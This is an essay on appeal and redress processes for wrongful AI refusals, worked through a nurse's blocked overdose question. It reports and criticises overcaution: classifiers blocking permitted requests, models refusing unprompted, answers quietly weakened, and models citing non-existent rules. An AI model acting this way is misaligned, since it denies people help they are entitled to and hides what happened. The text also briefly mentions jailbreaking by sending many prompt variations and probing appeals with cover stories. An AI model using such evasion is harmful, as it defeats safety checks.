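The nurse can't appeal without knowing that a safeguard affected the response. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, divide redress into four steps: starting the process, choosing where to complain, collecting evidence and responding to the decision. People often fail at the first step because they don't know that an AI system has affected them.

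Under Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research, users would have received deliberately weakened answers without knowing it, so they would have had no reason to appeal. Goldman reported Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At a service with 100 million requests a day, that would be 30,000 requests a day.

Even when a developer makes a fallback visible, the user may not see the notice. If the nurse's hospital built its own assistant on a developer's API, the notice goes to the hospital's software, which may not display it. Anthropic's API normally marks the point where one model takes over from another. But for about an hour after a fallback, it can send later messages in the conversation straight to the fallback model. Those answers don't carry the marker, so the software has to check other fields to find out which model answered. A developer should require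 operators to show users every fallback, including these later ones.

If the model itself refuses, there may be no safeguard to trigger a notice. The developer could use a classifier to detect refusals and add a link to the appeal form. In the Oversight Board's test of protest flyers and poems, such classifiers were right 97% of the time.

Clear notices matter to people who turn to a model in distress. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, all in the United States, and then interviewed 16 of them. Interviewees described refusals as shaming, and some felt betrayed. When one man remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the model replied that it couldn't give medical advice, and he began to wonder what the company would do with what he had said.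 Another user preferred an open refusal to a polite change of subject, because she could at least tell that something she had said had triggered it.

The reason in the notice should come from the system's records, since a model's own explanation may cite a rule that doesn't exist. The nurse's notice could read: "Our toxicology safeguard blocked this request because it asks about harmful doses. We allow questions about treating an overdose." If the model declined by itself, the notice should state that no separate safeguard acted and that the cause is unknown. A judge model could then compare the request with the policy, but its verdict would be a new decision and wouldn't explain the original refusal.

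A kind explanation for a refusal can also be misleading. One interviewee liked how Replika, a companion app, apologises that it is still learning to talk about a topic. This spares the user from feeling at fault. But if a policy caused the refusal, the message hides the policy and leaves the user nothing to contest. A developer could be more honest, and still avoid blaming the user, by adding that the safeguard sometimes blocks harmless questions.

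### The record

Users rarely have the evidence to show that a refusal was wrong. Pi and Proctor describe teachers in Houston who suspected that an algorithm had rated them unfairly but couldn't check, because the software company treated the algorithm as a trade secret. A saved record protects users who might not be believed. When an Instagram user described a troubling exchange with the chatbot of an American eating disorders charity, a senior official at the charity at first accused the user of lying.

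To judge the nurse's appeal, a reviewer would need:

| Item | In the nurse's case |
|---|---|
| The request and everything else the safeguard read | The question and the pasted patient notes |
| The operator's instructions | A statement that the users are clinical staff, if the hospital built the product |
| The policy in force at the time | The ban on helping with poisoning and the exception for clinical questions |
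| The safeguard, its version and its score | The toxicology classifier, with a score just above the threshold for blocking |
| The answer the user received | General advice from the fallback model |
| The user's explanation | The patient's situation and why the dose matters |

The patient notes may have caused the block. A reviewer who sees only the question might find it harmless and never discover that a list of drugs in the notes triggered the classifier.

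Anthropic's API already returns part of this record. A response after a fallback includes an ID, the category of the refusal and the names of both models. It has no field for the version of the policy or classifier, though the company may log it internally. Without the version, a reviewer could apply August's rules to a block from June.

The record also has to last until somebody files an appeal. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company stores data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that otherwise have zero-retention agreements. A 30-day appeal window would therefore need no extra storage for those models, as long as filing an appeal stopped the deletion.

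### Asking for context

Social media users readily explain themselves when a platform asks. After the "two buttons" case, Meta let people add context to their appeals, on Facebook from August 2023 and on Instagram from November. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), Meta received more than seven million appeals in February 2024 from people whose content it had removed under its hate speech rules. Eight in ten used the option to add context. Of these, one in five said their content was meant "to raise awareness", and one in three chose "it was a joke".

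This comes to about 5.6 million explanations in a month, including 1.1 million claims of awareness-raising and 1.9 million jokes. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board’s Impact on Meta* (2024) cautions that the figures are estimates. The appeals may also not all have concerned hate speech. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* gives a total of more than 7.3 million for 1–28 February and describes the feature as available for any policy.

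The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* credits the feature with limiting wrongful removals of satire and similar posts. The February figures can't confirm this because they count explanations, not changed decisions, and some of the 1.9 million jokes were presumably also hate speech.

For refusals, an open question such as "What do you need the answer for?" would be better than a menu, because a menu that lists "clinical care" shows a dishonest user what to choose. The nurse could write that the patient took the tablets over several hours and that the team must decide whether to start the antidote. A liar could write this too, but would need to know more to make it convincing.

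The reviewer should ask for proof of a user's claim only if the claim affects the decision. If the policy lets anyone ask about treating an overdose, it doesn't matter whether the user is a nurse. If only clinicians may have a more detailed answer, a hospital could confirm that the user is on its staff.

A model would often do better to ask a question before refusing. Users in the mental-health study wanted the model to check what they meant. Professionals compared this with how they assess a suicidal patient, asking about plans, means and intent and becoming more concerned with each worrying answer. A model could similarly ask the nurse, "Are you trying to treat someone who has taken too much?" Asking makes sense for medical facts that anyone can look up, but not for a request about making a virus more contagious.

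Platforms have shown that they can prompt users early and at scale. Meta warns people who are about to post something that may break its rules, so that they can edit it first. Over 12 weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered the warning.

### A reviewer who can disagree

An appeal is pointless if it only repeats the original decision. In the case about Gaza's Al-Shifa Hospital, Meta's systems removed a video and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score with no human review.

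Adding human reviewers isn't enough either. Gizmodo reported that six of the seven human moderators who reviewed three posts about abortion made the wrong decision. Meta couldn't give the Oversight Board any details about why. Whoever reviews the nurse's appeal should therefore have some clinical knowledge and write down a short reason for the decision. It would also help if the reviewer read the request and the policy before seeing the classifier's score, because a high score could easily influence them.

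The nurse's question is hard to classify even with good rules because it is about both patient care and toxicology. The reviewer needs the authority either to decide that the question is clinical and release the answer, or to pass the question to the people who write the policy.

The developer must also tell the reviewer which standard to apply. If the reviewer only checks whether the classifier worked as designed, users will lose almost all appeals against blocks that result from a deliberate safety margin. It would be better for the reviewer to ask whether the written policy permits the request, and to record separately whether the block was an accident or part of the safety margin. The developer could still keep the margin, but it would have a better idea of how often the margin blocks permitted requests.

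Employees may be reluctant to overrule their colleagues, so users need somewhere else to go if the developer rejects their appeal. Pi and Proctor discuss a proposal by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, for an AI ombudsman who would help people affected by AI. Ombudsmen settle disputes more cheaply and quickly than courts. An AI ombudsman would still need the developer's records, and Appeals Centre Europe's experience with missing material suggests they wouldn't always get them.

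### A time limit

The nurse needs an answer within minutes, so even a fast human review would probably come too late for the patient. The nurse should call a poisons information service instead of waiting. An automatic second check could help in time, while the human ruling would mainly help later users.

A developer could promise an automatic check within seconds, a human decision on health questions within one working day, and a decision on most other subjects within a week. These limits are demanding compared with the two months Appeals Centre Europe takes on average, but reviewing a chat usually takes less investigation than reviewing a dispute with an outside company.

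The developer also has to decide what happens if it misses the deadline. For a poem or a translation, the user could win automatically, as happens at Appeals Centre Europe when a platform sends nothing. That would be dangerous for requests about weapons, since anyone could flood the system with appeals and wait for the deadline to pass. For those requests, a missed deadline should send the case to a senior reviewer, and the developer should publish how often this happens.

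### What the nurse gets

Pi and Proctor list five remedies that international law recognises for human rights violations. They can be adapted to the nurse's case:

- *Restitution* would be an answer from the model the nurse originally asked.
- *Compensation* could be a refund, if the developer charged for the blocked request.
- *Rehabilitation* means help with recovery, which the nurse doesn't need but a person refused during a crisis might.
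- *Satisfaction* would be an admission that the block was a mistake.
- *Guarantees of non-repetition* would be a change to the classifier or policy.

The developer should also correct the user's account history, because a mistaken flag could last much longer than the conversation. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if the company's automated systems flag a consumer's chat as a violation, it may keep the chat for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Filing an appeal shouldn't count against the user, and Moreira and colleagues include safeguards against retaliation in their measure of contestability.

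An answer that comes a day later may help little if the person was in distress when they were refused. The professionals in the mental-health study pointed out that a therapist who breaks a client's trust, for instance by calling the police, can work to repair it afterwards. Models have no such process, but the developer could at least reopen the conversation, admit the mistake and offer to continue.

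A correct refusal can also hurt the user. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had been right. He would probably have lost an appeal. The survey averages show a similar pattern. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, participants rated refusals at 3.49 in the short term and 4.07 in the long term. They were rating written scenarios drawn mostly from online complaints, so the averages don't describe a typical refusal.

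### What later users get

The nurse's ruling can help other people only if it reaches whoever can fix the cause. The right fix depends on what went wrong:

| Cause of the wrongful refusal | What the developer should change |
|---|---|
| The classifier missed a clear exception | Its training and test examples |
| The exception was ambiguous | The wording of the policy |
| The safety margin covered the request | Possibly the threshold, if policy staff accept the added risk |
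| The model declined without a safeguard | The model's training |

The reason a reviewer gives for granting an appeal determines who else the ruling covers. If the reviewer allows the question because the hospital confirmed the nurse's job, the ruling covers only verified staff. If the reviewer allows it because the message asks how to assess or treat a suspected overdose, the ruling also covers a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets. The second reason is better here, since the parent's need is just as urgent and the information is widely available.

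The developer could then write perhaps 50 variations of the request, with other medicines, patients and languages. It should pair them with similar requests that the policy forbids, such as how to hide the drug in someone's drink. A new classifier would have to allow the first group and block the second before release. This is safer than adding the nurse's chat to the training data, because a reviewer can be wrong, as Meta's reviewers were about the Adderall post.

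The change might take days if a judge model applies the policy, but it usually takes longer if a classifier does. Anthropic released its revised biology classifier about two months after Fable 5's launch.

### How many reviewers?

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and blocks 0.1% of them, or 100,000. If users appeal 2% of the blocks, reviewers get 2,000 appeals a day. At ten minutes each, these take about 333 hours. If each reviewer spends seven hours a day on cases, the service needs about 48 reviewers on duty each day. If reviewers work five days a week, covering all seven days would require about 67 people, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave.

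At an invented cost of $60 an hour, this comes to $20,000 a day or $7.3 million a year. A large developer could afford that, since it is only a fiftieth of a cent per request. But the number of reviewers depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Appeals a day | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 48 |
| An automatic check settles half the appeals | 1,000 | 24 |
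| Each case takes 30 minutes | 2,000 | 143 |
| Users appeal 10% of blocks | 10,000 | 238 |
| The service blocks 1% of requests | 20,000 | 476 |

The fourth row is quite possible if appealing takes only one click. Meta received 7.3 million appeals in 28 days, or about 260,000 a day. At ten minutes per appeal, that would occupy about 6,200 reviewers. A short question about context might discourage careless appeals, but a long form would also discourage people with a good case.

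### Appeal, second review or audit?

A developer could also have another model automatically review each block, or let outside auditors check a sample of refusals. The three approaches have different strengths:

| | Individual appeal | Automatic second review | Outside audit of a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to days | Seconds | Weeks to months |
| Cost | High per case | Low per case | Moderate, and independent of the number of appeals |
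| Independence | Low with the developer's own staff, higher with an ombudsman | Low | High, if the auditor draws the sample |
| Finds errors nobody reported | No | Yes, if it covers every block, but it may repeat the first system's mistakes | Yes, but it fixes few of them directly |

Suppose that 30,000 of the 100,000 daily blocks are wrongful, and that 1,500 of the 2,000 appeals concern one of these. Even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they fix only 5% of the wrongful blocks. People who write well and have spare time will probably be overrepresented among the winners.

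A second model that checks all 100,000 blocks might recognise 60% of the wrongful ones and release 18,000 answers almost immediately. If it also released 0.5% of the 70,000 correctly blocked requests, 350 people a day would get help that the policy forbids. That error rate might be acceptable for rude limericks, but not for virology. A second model is less useful if it was trained similarly to the first, because both may treat every mention of a toxic dose as a threat.

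An auditor who re-judged a random sample of 1,000 blocks would find about 300 wrongful ones, and could estimate the true rate of wrongful blocks to within about three percentage points. At ten minutes per block, one reviewer would need 24 days. The auditor should also sample conversations that no safeguard blocked, since the model may have refused or weakened an answer by itself.

Audits are good at finding patterns that no individual can see. Pi and Proctor describe how iTutorGroup's hiring software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. To each applicant, the rejection looked like an isolated case. Similarly, the nurse cannot know that a classifier blocks overdose questions twice as often in Portuguese as in English.

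Moreira and colleagues' contestability score gives a system one point for internal audits and two for independent external ones. A company can give outsiders access without publishing everything. For example, the Oversight Board disclosed in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026) that it had early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system, which uses language models. The Board also asked for public comments on how such systems should handle appeals, human review and audits.

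For low-risk subjects, a second model should check every block, and people should decide the appeals that remain. For dangerous subjects, where a second model could release the wrong answer, human reviewers and auditors have to do more of the work.

### Objections

#### Users can rephrase the request

Most refused users will reword their request or try another service. One user in the mental-health study switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. For someone who wants a poem, either is quicker than an appeal. But if the nurse finds wording that works, the classifier will still block the next person who makes the same request. Repeated attempts can also look suspicious, because attackers sometimes send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets through.

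The developer could look for mistaken refusals without waiting for appeals by sampling conversations in which a user reworded a blocked request and then got an answer, and checking whether the original request was harmless. This sample would miss users who gave up after the first refusal, so an audit would still have to look for them.

#### Reasons help people evade safeguards

A notice that quotes the words that triggered a classifier would help an attacker remove them. The developer can instead tell the user which rule and exception are relevant, show the trigger only to the reviewer, and let auditors see the thresholds in confidence. For the nurse's question, naming the rule and exception would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker, because the exception for treating overdoses isn't secret.

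Someone could also learn from the outcomes of appeals by filing many with different cover stories to see which one succeeds, so the developer would need to limit appeals per account and watch for similar ones. No design fully solves the problem for the most dangerous subjects, because a reason detailed enough for an honest virologist to contest may also help a dishonest one get around the rule. The honest virologist would have to accept a vague reason and rely on an auditor to check the rule.

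#### Reviewers would read private chats

A developer can ask for consent when a user appeals and let the user choose which messages to share. The nurse could remove the patient's name before anyone reads the notes. Anthropic already allows only a small set of approved reviewers to read the conversations it keeps under its 30-day rule, and it records each access in a tamper-proof log. A developer could apply the same controls to appeals.

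However, the message a user leaves out may be the one that caused the block. Some people won't want a stranger to read about their suicidal thoughts, no matter how good the controls are. They could choose to have only an automatic review, but they would lose the chance of a human decision.

Audits are harder to reconcile with privacy because they include people who never asked for a review. Auditors could use volunteers' chats and invented requests, but volunteers probably have less sensitive conversations than other users, so the auditors would know the least about the refusals most important to vulnerable people. Removing names helps somewhat, but a detailed personal story can still identify someone.

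#### Some refusals should be final

A request for help making a nerve agent should stay blocked whatever the user's explanation. A developer can publish a short list of such subjects and let users appeal only by arguing that their request isn't about a listed subject. The nurse could still win an appeal, because a question about treating a paracetamol overdose has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

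A scientist who works on defences against nerve agents might lose every appeal, even with an excellent reason for asking. Such scientists should seek vetted access instead, but those who don't qualify would have no remedy. Preventing mass casualties justifies this if the list of restricted subjects stays short, and auditors should check that the developer doesn't add subjects merely because they are embarrassing or expensive to review.
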